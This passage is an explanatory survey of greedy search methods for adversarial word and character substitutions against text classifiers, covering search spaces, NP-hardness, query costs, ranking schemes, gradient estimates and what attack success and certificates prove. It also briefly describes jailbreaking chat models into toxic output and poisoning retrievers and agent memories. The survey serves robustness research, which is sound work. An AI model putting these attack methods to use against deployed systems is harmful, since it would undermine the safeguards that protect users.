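# Greedy search for adversarial changes to text: how it works, what it guarantees and where it fails

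## Changing text to fool a model as a search problem

An adversarial example in text is a passage that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong while a human reader still understands it as before. The oldest cases are emails worded to get past spam filters, which Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) trace back to 2004 in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. Researchers now produce such texts too, partly to prepare for real attackers and partly to learn how a model behaves in the worst case. Finding one is a search problem, because a text can be changed in many places and in several ways at each place. The usual method is greedy search, which makes the single best change, keeps it, and repeats.

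*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for such experiments, gives a harmless example. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive, with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

The classifier in this example is the *victim model*. Each of the five words is a *position*, and swapping "Perfect" for "Spotless" is one *substitution*. The *score* is the number the search maximises. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of search algorithms, uses one minus the probability of the correct label, so the score of the actor sentence starts at 0.01 and ends close to 1. Running the victim model once on one text is one *query*, and the number of queries is the usual measure of a search's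 efficiency.

Morris and colleagues split every attack into four parts. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. A transformation generates candidate changes, such as synonyms from a thesaurus or swapped letters. Constraints rule out candidates that stray too far from the original, for instance in meaning or grammar. The search method determines which remaining candidates to try, and in what order. The transformation and constraints together define the *search space*, the set of all texts the attacker may use. The search method affects only whether the attacker finds the texts in that space that would fool the model.

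*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), divides attacks on classifiers into two kinds by their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, so the search scores each candidate text by the probability the model assigns to that label. When there are only two labels, the two goals are the same.

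Attackers also differ in what they can see. Someone who has the model's parameters can compute gradients, which describe how the score responds to small changes in the model's input. Someone who can only submit texts may get back a probability for each label, or only the top label. With only the top label, the attacker has no gradually changing score to guide the search. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a heavily altered text that already fools the model, then searches for the text that is most fluent and most similar to the original while still fooling the model, within a fixed limit on queries.

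### Why gradient steps do not carry over from images

The standard attack on images follows the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel's value changes. The attacker shifts all the pixels a little in the favourable direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. This works because the image is still valid after small changes to its pixel values.

Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. For example, there is no text one hundredth of the way from "Perfect" to "Spotless". Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) explain in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* that a model defined on a discrete set of texts has no derivative with respect to the text, and that the norms used to measure distance between images do not define a meaningful change of wording.

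A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the score has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step away from the embedding of "Perfect" generally lands on a point that belongs to no word. To get back to text, the search has to jump to the embedding of an actual word, and the gradient is only reliable near the starting point. Lei and colleagues note that the embeddings of synonyms may not be close, and that common network components such as the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, break the smoothness that the gradient estimate relies on. So a gradient can suggest which words to try, but following it does not by itself produce a text.

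The limits that researchers place on image attacks also fit text badly. For images, each pixel may often vary independently within a small interval. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) point out in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* that a box of such intervals, drawn around the embeddings of all sentences with a few substitutions, also contains sentences in which every word has changed.

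Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried both routes on chat models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* and found a large practical difference. By adjusting an input image with gradient steps, they made all four of the image-reading models they tested produce a chosen toxic output in every trial. When they changed only text, up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), the better of two published search methods succeeded against the chat model Vicuna in at most 8% of cases. The comparison is not quite even, because the image attack had no tight limit on the size of the change, though the changes it needed were small.

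### How many texts there are to search

Suppose a text has W words and each word has T possible substitutions. Counting the choice to leave it alone, each word has T + 1 options, so the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1,

where the −1 removes the original.

Several experiments on synonym substitution use the limit T = 8. A ten-word sentence then has 9^10 − 1 = 3,486,784,400 altered versions, and testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 40 days. A 200-word review has around 10^191 altered versions, too many for any computer to test.

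Real counts are lower, because constraints leave many words with fewer than eight substitutes or none. For long texts, they are still far too high to check every version. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the permitted versions of film reviews in the IMDB dataset and found a median of 10^31 per review and a maximum of 10^271.

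Attackers usually also cap the number of substitutions, and a low cap makes the search much smaller. With at most three substitutions, the ten-word sentence has 64,400 altered versions, which can easily be tested in an afternoon. The 200-word review has about 674 million. But Lei and colleagues let their attack change up to 20% of the words, or 40 words in the review. With T = 8, that cap still leaves more than 10^78 texts.

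### The formal problem and why it is hard

Write x_i for the word at position i, and number its substitutes from 1 to T, with 0 standing for the original word. A candidate text is then a list l = (l_1, …, l_W), in which l_i is the number of the word chosen at position i. Since the list has one entry per position, no position can take two substitutions at once. If F(l) is the score of the resulting text, the problem is, in the formulation of Lei and colleagues:

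maximise F(l), subject to at most m of the entries l_1, …, l_W being different from 0.

The same problem has a second form that is useful for proofs. For a set S of positions, let f(S) be the highest score that substitutions confined to S can reach. The task is then to find the set S of at most m positions that maximizes f(S). Computing f(S) exactly can require testing (T + 1)^|S| texts, where |S| is the number of positions in S.

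The search is hard because substitutions *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the others. Without interaction, each substitution would add a fixed amount to the score, and one could test each substitution once, keep the best at each position and take the m positions with the largest gains. That would take about W × T queries, or 1,600 for the 200-word review, even though the number of candidates would be just as large.

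Lei and colleagues prove that with interactions the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7, 12 and 20 and the target is 22. We can build a four-word text whose words have these numbers as embeddings, and give each word a single substitute with embedding 0. Keeping a word keeps its number in the sum, and substituting it drops the number. The model adds up the embeddings, and the score is minus the squared distance between the sum and 22. The score reaches its maximum of 0 exactly when the kept numbers add up to 22, which happens here when only the fourth word is substituted, since 3 + 7 + 12 = 22. An algorithm that always found the best text in polynomial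 time could therefore solve every subset sum problem in polynomial time.

The printed proof mistakenly maximises the squared distance when it should minimise it. With that corrected, the convex function is a loss that the attacker minimises, rather than an output that the attacker maximises. The stated result, that the problem is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers, still holds. With suitable word vectors in many dimensions, maximising the squared length of their sum, which is a convex function, is the same task as max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

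More recently, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the result to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* considers whether some prompt of limited length brings the model's loss on a task below a given level. Deciding this is NP-complete, and finding the best such prompt is NP-hard, even when the task consists of a single question and answer. This problem is closely related to word substitution but differs from it because the attacker writes a whole string to go in front of the input instead of replacing words inside it.

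*MEMSAD* (2026), on poisoned memories in AI agents, traces the difficulty to the requirement that edits use real tokens. For encoders built from linear pieces, finding the fewest token edits that evade detection is NP-hard. If the attacker could choose embeddings freely, the problem could be solved in polynomial time within any one region where the same pieces are active.

All of these are worst-case results. They apply to methods that must work for every model and every text, and the subset sum proof uses a model that nobody would train in practice. We need other theorems and experiments to learn how hard the search is on an ordinary classifier and how close a fast method gets to the best text.

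### What success and failure prove

A successful search proves that the model can be fooled, because it finds a permitted text that the model gets wrong. Anyone can check that text with one query, however crude the search method was. If the search fails, we learn only that the texts it tested do not fool the model.

Repeating the failure on many inputs does not fix this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if an attack fails on all of n randomly drawn inputs then, with confidence 1 − δ, its success rate on inputs drawn the same way is at most ln(1/δ)/n. For 300 failures in a row and 95% confidence, the bound is 1%. It applies only to that search procedure, and a different one might succeed on all 300 inputs.

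A search can fail even when a successful attack exists, so its failure doesn't prove that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues measured how often this happens. They placed token sequences in front of passages from Wikipedia, trying every sequence of a given length, or a million random ones when there were too many, and recorded which token the language model GPT-2 produced next. Each rare output they found gave them a test case with a known solution. They then tested whether two published search methods, ARCA and GBDA, could find sequences that triggered the same outputs. ARCA succeeded in 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. When the methods could use ten times as many tokens, these figures rose to 30.6% and 9.5%.

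Failing to find a change that fools the model does prove robustness if the search was exhaustive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a short film-review sentence, "you 've seen them a million times .", with up to three typos, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. That allows 2,951 variants, few enough to test them all. If the model gives every variant the same label as the original, it is robust to these typos on that sentence.

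The other way to prove robustness is to compute a mathematical bound. Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each layer of the network that is guaranteed to contain every value the permitted combinations of substitutions can produce. If even the worst value in the final range gives the right label, no text in the search space can fool the model, so there is no need to test 10^31 reviews one by one. But because the ranges are wider than they need to be, the model may still be robust when the worst value gives a wrong label, so a failed certificate is as inconclusive as a failed attack.

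The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds a text that achieves its goal. *True robust accuracy* is the share of all inputs in the test set that the model classifies correctly under every text in the search space. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack on those 900 succeeds on 540 of them. The attack success rate is 60%. The model still classifies the other 360 correctly under this attack, so its true robust accuracy is at most 36% and could be zero.

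Accuracy under attack is always an upper limit on a model's true accuracy against the worst allowed changes. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point for images, where a stronger attack lowers the limit and brings it closer to the true figure. Certificates give a lower limit. On IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues found that a normally trained model kept 8% accuracy under attack, while a model trained to have tight bounds kept 75%. The 8% is damning because the true figure can't be higher. The 75% also comes from an attack, so only the share of reviews with a certificate is guaranteed.

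Published figures for robust accuracy also depend on how attack results are counted. *AdaptDel* (2025) excludes skipped inputs and counts an input as robust if the attack either ran out of options or reached a limit of 3,000 queries. A lower limit would stop the same attack earlier on some inputs, so the reported robustness could rise without any change in the model.

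## Testing one substitution at a time: exact and importance-ranked greedy search

Exact greedy search finds the best change in each round by testing every substitution that is still available:

1. Score the original text with the victim model.
2. At each position that still has its original word, try every substitution. Discard the texts that break a constraint and score the rest.
3. Keep the text with the highest score.
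4. If the victim model now gives a wrong label, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, unless no substitution remains or the text has reached the limit on changes.

Suppose a classifier has two labels, and the score is the log-odds of the wrong one, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the right label's probability. The label flips when the score passes 0. The original text scores −3, which gives the wrong label a probability of about 5%. Position A has two possible substitutions, which add 1.0 and 0.4 to the score. Position B has one that adds 0.8, and position C has one that adds 1.5. Each substitution adds the same amount regardless of what else has changed.

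| Round | Scores of the texts tested | Change kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A (+1.0): −2.0; A (+0.4): −2.6; B: −2.2; C: −1.5 | C |
| 2 | A (+1.0): −0.5; A (+0.4): −1.1; B: −0.7 | A (+1.0) |
| 3 | B: +0.3 | B |

The label flips after 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 queries, not counting the one for the original text, and the wrong label then has a probability of about 57%. Exhaustive search has 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 altered texts to test. Only one of them scores above 0, since the weaker substitution at A leaves the score at −0.3, so the search needs all 11 queries if it tests that text last.

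The number of tests that exact greedy search saves grows quickly with sentence length. A ten-word sentence with T = 8 has 3.5 billion altered versions, and the search tests at most 440 of them.

An attacker who knew that the substitutions' effects are additive would need only four queries here. Exact greedy search retests the remaining substitutions in every round because substitutions usually interact.

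### What the queries add up to

With W positions and T substitutions at each, the first round takes WT queries, and each later round has one position fewer to test. After m changes, the total is

T × [W + (W − 1) + … + (W − m + 1)] = T × [mW − m(m − 1)/2].

If the search continues until it has changed every word, it makes T × W(W + 1)/2 queries. The number of queries is therefore of order W²T, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many.

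Importance-ranked greedy search avoids most of the retesting. It gives each position an importance score, usually at one query per position, and sorts the positions once. It then works down the list, testing the T substitutions at each position and keeping the best. The search takes W + mT queries for m changes and at most W + WT, which is of order WT.

With T = 8, the formulas give these maximum query counts:

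| Search | 20-word text | 200-word text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact greedy, all words changed | 1,680 | 160,800 |
| Exact greedy, at most 20% of words changed | 592 | 57,760 |
| Ranked greedy, all words changed | 180 | 1,800 |
| Ranked greedy, at most 20% of words changed | 52 | 520 |

Real searches usually stop sooner. Yoo and colleagues counted queries per successful attack on BERT classifiers, with substitutes taken from nearby word embeddings. On the fairly long Yelp reviews, exact greedy search used 810 queries and a ranked search used 189. On the short sentence pairs of the SNLI dataset, exact greedy search used only 7 queries and the ranked search used 22. A ranked search uses one query for every position before it tests any substitutions, which takes more queries than it saves when one or two changes are enough.

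*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a ranked attack that starts with up to 50 synonyms for each word. For a 215-word film review, the formula would allow almost 11,000 queries. The attack averaged 1,134 against BERT, because its filters remove many synonyms and most searches succeed before the end of the list. For 20-word reviews the average was 166, so the number of queries grew roughly in line with length.

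### Ranking by removing or masking a word

TextFooler ranks words by deleting each in turn and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion also changes the label, it adds the rise in the probability of the new label, so with two labels the fall counts double. The attack then skips common function words and works down the list, making a change only if it lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. When several synonyms at a position would flip the label, it picks the one that best preserves the meaning of the sentence rather than the one with the highest score.

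Deletion measures how much the model relies on the original word. Ranking by deletion works if the permitted substitutes have their largest effects where that reliance is greatest, which isn't always the case. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a weight for each word and labels a review positive if the total is above 0. In "A brilliant and funny film", "brilliant" has a weight of 2.0 and its only substitute, "superb", has 1.9. "Funny" has a weight of 0.8 and its only substitute, "laughable", has −1.0. The other words add −1.5, so the total is 1.3. Deletion ranks "brilliant" first, but replacing it lowers the total by only 0.1. Replacing "funny" lowers it by 1.8 and flips the label. Exact greedy search finds that change in its first round, while the ranked search needs two changes and fails if the limit is one. The loss from ranking with an approximation instead of the true score is *estimation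 error*.

*BufferSearch* (2023), a later attack designed to use fewer queries, keeps TextFooler's ranking but prints the second part of the formula with its sign reversed. With two labels, the two parts would then cancel for words whose deletion flips the label, giving those words zero importance. The reversed sign is presumably a misprint, but anyone implementing the formula from the paper should check it.

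*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, an attack that ranks words by replacing each one with the "unknown" token that a model uses for words outside its vocabulary. This keeps the other words in their places, and works best if the token is neutral. It suits DeepWordBug particularly well because the attack then misspells the top-ranked words. A word-level model treats most misspellings as unknown, so the ranking measures nearly the same change that the attack will make. Attacks that substitute synonyms don't have this advantage. In the simple classifier above, the unknown token has the same weight wherever it appears, so the ranking again puts "brilliant" ahead of "funny".

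Gao and colleagues also proposed two scores for models that read a text in order. The head score of a word is the change in the model's output when it reads that word after the preceding ones. This score can be badly wrong when the meaning depends on what follows. In "hardly a masterpiece", for example, the head score of "hardly" is calculated before the model has read "masterpiece". The tail score compares the model's output on the text from the word onward with its output on the same text without that word. It takes "masterpiece" into account but ignores everything before "hardly". Their combined score is the head score plus a chosen multiple of the tail score.

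Greedy Attack, from *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), chooses all the positions to change before choosing any words. It masks each position on its own with a blank value and selects the k positions where masking is most likely to change the label. It then fills them one after another with the best word from a fixed list. In the paper's experiments on word-based models, the list held the 500 most frequent words, so a 200-word text with k = 5 would take about 200 + 5 × 500 = 2,700 queries.

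The method relies on the approximation that masking a position together with k − 1 others has much the same effect as masking it alone. This fails when words are repeated, as in "A wonderful, wonderful film". Suppose a classifier counts only the strongest positive word, here "wonderful" with a weight of 2, and adds 0.1 for "film". Masking either "wonderful" changes nothing, because the other remains, so "film" ranks first. With k = 2 the attack can then select at most one "wonderful", although masking both would remove nearly all the positive evidence. Deletion and unknown-token rankings fail here in the same way, and exact greedy search can too, because its first round also tests only single changes. No method that scores the two words separately would fix this, because the effect of masking one depends on whether the other is masked.

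### Ranking by what the substitutes can do

Probability weighted word saliency, or PWWS, includes the substitutes in the ranking. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, first test every substitute on the original text and keep the best one for each position. Let ΔP_i be the fall in the probability of the correct label that this substitute causes at position i. Let S_i be the word's saliency, the fall when the unknown token takes its place. The attack sorts the positions by

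H_i = ΔP_i × e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k).

The sum is the same for every position, so only ΔP_i × e^(S_i) affects the order. S_i is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the weights can differ by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, though they usually differ far less. A word with a saliency of 0.1 gets only 11% more weight than a word with a saliency of 0, so the order mostly follows the measured gains.

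PWWS would rank "funny" ahead of "brilliant" in the earlier example. In one of the attacks that Ren and colleagues print, this same substitution of "laughable" for "funny" changes a film review's classification from 97% positive to 75% negative.

The saliency weight can still put the positions in the wrong order. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.5 and a gain of 0.20, and another has a saliency of 0 and a gain of 0.30. Before normalization, their scores are 0.20 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.33 and 0.30 × e^0 = 0.30, so PWWS ranks the second word lower despite its larger gain. PWWS also chooses each word's substitute at the start, using gains measured on the original text, and does not test the alternatives again, even when earlier changes have made another synonym better.

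Testing all the substitutes in advance takes many queries. The ranking takes W + WT queries and each change takes one more, so with T = 8 the maximum is 200 queries for a 20-word text and 2,000 for a 200-word text. A version that retests the substitutes as it goes down the list made more queries than exact greedy search in 8 of Yoo and colleagues' 15 experiments.

### Random order and reading order

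Some searches save the queries needed for ranking by trying positions in random order instead. Random order suits texts in which most positions are about equally useful, but does badly when only a few words matter. If 5 words in a 200-word review can change the score, the first of them comes at position 33.5 on average in a random order, and by then the search may have made dozens of useless changes.

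*It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) introduces Morpheus, a method designed to test whether models can handle the grammar of second-language and dialect speakers. Morpheus works through the text from left to right. At each noun, verb or adjective, it tries the other inflected forms, such as "returned" for "return", and keeps the one that most increases the model's loss. Most words have fewer than five forms, so testing them all takes little compute.

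Tan and colleagues considered choosing each word's form independently, testing it in the original text, so that all the tests could run in parallel. Choosing the forms in sequence worked better in their preliminary experiments, as expected for models that read each word in context.

A search in reading order ignores which positions are most useful. If the worked example started at −2 instead of −3, exact greedy search would flip the label with two changes, C and then A. A left-to-right search would change A, B and C, so it would fail if the limit were two changes. This is less of a problem for Morpheus because it doesn't limit the number of changes. Its sequence of choices can still end in a local maximum, so if the first pass fails, Tan and colleagues run the search again on the reversed text.

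Experiments give quite different impressions of how much a good order helps. When Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with random selection and held the share of changed words fixed, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. Yoo and colleagues instead let the attack continue through the whole text in random order, and its success rate came within five percentage points of deletion ranking's in 12 of 15 settings.

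These results are consistent with each other if the order mainly determines how many words the search has to change. On Yelp reviews that every method in the benchmark attacked successfully, exact greedy search changed 3.4% of the words, deletion ranking 6.9% and random order 8.2%. A poor order therefore hinders the attacker most when the limit on changes is tight.

Ren and colleagues also tested replacing words in reading order and in order of saliency alone. Saliency order was the stronger attack in three of six tests, weaker in two and equal in one. PWWS, which combines saliency with the measured gains from substitution, beat both in all six. How much the model relies on a word seems to be a less useful guide than the measured effect of replacing it.

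### Early choices that stay

Three other procedures look similar to these searches but work differently. In *greedy decoding*, a language model writes text by outputting the token it assigns the highest probability at each step. It extends a text from left to right, whereas greedy search for adversarial changes edits an existing text and scores each complete version with a victim model. *Coordinate descent* optimises one position while holding the others fixed, and can return to the same position many times. *Hill climbing* moves to a better neighbouring text, and can undo a change if the original words count as options.

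Most text attacks do neither of these last two things, because they change each word at most once. All the searches that Yoo and colleagues compared follow this rule. Roth and colleagues say the rule is widely used and explain that it limits drift in meaning, since a synonym of a synonym may no longer fit the original.

Exact greedy search does not undo an early mistake. Suppose the score starts at −2. Position A has two substitutions, worth 1.0 and 0.6 on their own, and position B has one worth 0.5. Combined with the change at B, the first substitution at A gives a total gain of 1.2 and the second gives 2.3. Exact greedy search picks the first because it gains more on its own, then changes B and ends at −0.8 with the label unchanged. Coordinate descent would return to A, test the second substitution with B already changed, and reach +0.3.

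Once the search has made as many changes as it is allowed, it can restore a word whose substitution contributes little and change a word in a better position instead.

A search can change the same word more than once without letting the meaning drift if it always chooses substitutes from synonyms of the original word. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) seems to allow this. In every round, the candidates at each position are neighbours of the original word, even if that position has already been changed, but never the original word itself. By contrast, the software library TextAttack forbids changing a word twice in its versions of both this attack and PWWS.

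### Origins and current defaults

Changing words one at a time until the label flips predates greedy search in this strict sense. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) altered an average of about 9 words in reviews of about 71 words and fooled their classifier on all 2,000 training reviews. Their algorithm does not specify how to select the next word, and it uses the signs of the gradient to choose the replacement without testing alternatives. It also has no constraint on meaning, and one altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

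Kuleshov and colleagues described exact greedy search in a submission to the ICLR 2018 conference. Each word had up to 15 candidate substitutes, and the search stopped once the target label reached a probability of 0.7 or half the words had changed. As a control, they also ran a search that made a random valid change in each round instead of the best one. On Yelp reviews, an LSTM classifier was 95.3% accurate on the original texts, 94.5% accurate after random changes and 24.0% accurate after greedy changes. The drop clearly came from selecting the substitutions, since random synonyms barely lowered accuracy.

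Ranked searches spread at about the same time. Ren and colleagues credit Samanta and Mehta (2017) with sorting words by saliency. DeepWordBug and Greedy Attack followed in 2018, TextFooler and PWWS in 2019, and Morpheus in 2020. By then ranking was the usual choice. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in TextAttack, eight used ranked greedy search and three used plain greedy search. Morpheus was one of those three, so TextAttack's version might not follow the original's left-to-right order.

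The library still offers both kinds. In TextAttack's documentation as of August 2026, the ranked search replaces each word with the unknown token to rank it, unless the user chooses another method. The documentation describes this setting as a reimplementation of TextFooler's search, although TextFooler deletes words instead. A researcher who relies on the default may therefore report results for a different ranking from the one in the paper they cite. The current list of attacks also includes A2T, which ranks words by gradient. For very long inputs, where even on the order of WT queries is too many, users can restrict the search to the first N words, but it then misses any successful attack that needs a change after them.

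## Using gradients to guess the best substitution

The first round of exact greedy search on a 200-word text takes up to 1,600 queries if each word has eight substitutes. An attacker who has the model's parameters can estimate all 1,600 results from one run of the model and one gradient calculation. The usual estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an attack that changes single characters to fool a news classifier. In one example, replacing the "d" in "mood" with a "P" changes the predicted topic of a story about Soweto from World (57% confidence) to Science and Technology (95% confidence).

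### The first-order estimate

Let J be the model's loss on the correct label, which the attacker wants to increase. Let e be the embedding at some position, and e′ the embedding of a possible substitute. The gradient ∇J at that position gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in e increases. If these rates stayed constant all the way from e to e′, the change in loss would be exactly the gradient times the step. Since they usually don't, this is only an approximation:

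J(e′) − J(e) ≈ ∇J · (e′ − e).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the embeddings have two entries, the current word is at (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1). Moving to a substitute at (0, −1) is a step of (−1, −1), so the estimated change is 0.5 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1) = +0.5. For a substitute at (2, 1), the estimated change is −0.5, so the search would rank the first substitute higher.

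One backward pass is enough for every position because backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the input embeddings together. The same pass is enough for every substitute because the gradient does not depend on e′. Each further substitution takes only a dot product, which is far less computation than running a neural network. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the two passes needed to estimate the whole round take about as much as three queries.

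The reduction in computation is larger when an attacker may use any character. With a 70-character alphabet, a 200-character text has 13,800 possible single-character replacements, and estimating the effects of all of them still takes only one forward and one backward pass.

After each change, Ebrahimi and colleagues compute a new gradient on the altered text, so each estimate takes the earlier changes into account. When they generate examples for training a more robust model, where speed matters more, they instead apply all the best-ranked replacements from a single gradient at once, which assumes that their effects add up. HotFlip makes the same assumption for insertions. Inserting a character shifts the rest of the word along by one, so HotFlip treats the insertion as a series of replacements and adds up their estimated effects.

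The formula can also estimate how important a word is. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to estimate how much each token contributes to the output of a reward model, which scores texts during language model training. The estimate takes one backward pass, while replacing each of N tokens with a blank one would take N forward passes. A ranked search could use the same estimate to avoid the W queries it makes to mask words.

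### The same estimate with one-hot inputs

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every character or word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the one that is present and 0 everywhere else. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) explain in *ADAPT* that this helps because a model normally looks up a token's embedding in a table, and the lookup has no derivative. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding and can be differentiated.

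Let x_a and x_b be the entries for tokens a and b at some position. Replacing a with b lowers x_a from 1 to 0 and raises x_b from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in loss is

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

By the chain rule, ∂J/∂x_b is the dot product of b's embedding and the gradient ∇J, and likewise for a. The difference is therefore ∇J · (e_b − e_a), the same as before. In the two-entry example, the one-hot gradient is 0.5 for the current word, 1.0 for the first substitute and 0 for the second. Subtracting the current word's 0.5 from each substitute's value gives the same estimates of +0.5 and −0.5.

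In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) suggest that AutoPrompt, a later search method, predicts the loss more accurately than HotFlip for two reasons. It uses embedding gradients instead of one-hot gradients, and it tests several candidates in each round. Both gradients give the same estimate for every substitution, so any improvement must come from testing several candidates.

### When the estimate picks the wrong substitution

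Suppose the score is v − v², where v is a single number. The current word is at v = 0, where the score is 0 and its slope is 1. One substitute is at v = 0.4 and another is at v = 1.5.

| Substitute | Estimated gain | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v = 0.4 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| v = 1.5 | +1.50 | −0.75 |

The estimate picks the second substitute, which lowers the score. This is only estimation error, because with one position there are no interactions between changes. Exact greedy search would find the better substitute with two queries.

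The error here is v², so it is 14 times as large for the distant substitute as for the near one. In general, the error for a smooth score is about half the curvature times the square of the step, so halving the distance to a substitute halves the estimated gain but cuts the error to about a quarter. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves that for language models, too, the error of a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of the change in embeddings.

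Word substitutions are often long steps, even between synonyms. A change that looks small to a reader can be large for the model. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a classifier that builds each word's representation from its characters. When they changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words to the new representation were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among them.

With ReLU functions, the estimate can miss a useful substitution altogether, rather than being too optimistic as in the earlier example. A ReLU outputs 0 for any negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Suppose the score is ReLU(v − 1) and the current word is at v = 0. The slope there is 0, so the estimated change for every substitute is 0, even though a substitute at v = 3 would raise the score by 2.

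Saturation, where a function flattens near its limits, has a similar effect. Suppose the log-odds of the wrong label are −8, which gives it a probability of 0.03%. A substitution that adds 10 to the log-odds would raise the probability to 88%, but the slope at the starting point predicts a rise of only 0.3 percentage points. With two labels, saturation at the output doesn't affect the ranking of substitutions, because it shrinks all the estimates by the same factor. The exception is when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

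Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem, because it shrinks some estimates and not others. Evidence comes from *attribution patching*, which applies the same first-order formula to a model's internal values. It estimates how the output would change if one internal value were replaced with the value it takes on another input. Making the replacement and running the model gives the true effect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared the rankings by estimated and true effect in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Many components with large true effects had low estimated ranks, especially those that feed into attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token contributes to the processing of another. Attention weights are computed with a softmax function, which is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1, so its gradient there is close to zero. Recomputing the attention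 weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, fixed most of these misses.

Kramár and colleagues also found cases where the gradient estimate is far too small because two effects nearly cancel. For example, suppose a replacement raises the score by 1.00 through one path in the network and lowers it by 0.90 through another, for a true gain of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 11%, the estimated gain is 0.001, a hundredth of the true gain.

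### Testing a shortlist with real queries

A search can catch many of these errors by using the gradient only to make a shortlist, then testing every substitution on the list with the victim model. If the search tests both substitutes in the v − v² example, it picks the one at 0.4. If it also keeps the current text whenever no candidate scores higher, a bad estimate can waste queries but can't lower the score.

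Testing does not help with good substitutions that never reach the shortlist. In the ReLU example, the substitute at v = 3 has an estimated gain of 0, so it would rank below any word with even a small positive estimate.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured how much a shortlist helps when attacking dense retrievers, which are search systems that compare texts by their embeddings. It ranked possible token replacements both by gradient and by true effect. The gradient put the best token first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 would include the best one only 0.03% of the time, so the gradient is clearly informative. But a search that uses only the gradient's first choice usually misses the best token, and one that tests the top ten still misses it 42% of the time.

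How a search spreads its shortlist over the text also matters. The version of HotFlip that Su and colleagues examined picks one position at random and tests the 150 tokens with the best estimates there. Their alternative tests the five tokens with the best estimates at each of 30 positions, also using 150 queries. In tests on one retriever, the alternative's shortlist contained the best candidate found by any of the compared methods in more than 85% of cases, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's. If none of the 150 candidates improves the text, the alternative tests the next five tokens at each position, so it can find good substitutions that the estimate ranked too low.

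Wu and colleagues tried to make the estimates more accurate by considering only replacements close to the current token. Their program looks for "glitch tokens", which language models fail to repeat correctly when asked, by searching for tokens that make the model's prediction very uncertain. In each round, it estimates this uncertainty for the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token, measures it exactly for the best eight, and moves to the one with the highest uncertainty. Detection generally got worse as they enlarged the neighbourhood, and dropped sharply when they removed the limit.

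Wu and colleagues think this happens because the estimate is inaccurate over long distances. That is plausible, but they measured how many glitch tokens the program found, not the error of the estimates. Earlier work they cite found that glitch tokens often cluster in embedding space, so searching near one may turn up others even if the gradient contributes little.

### Choosing positions by the size of the gradient

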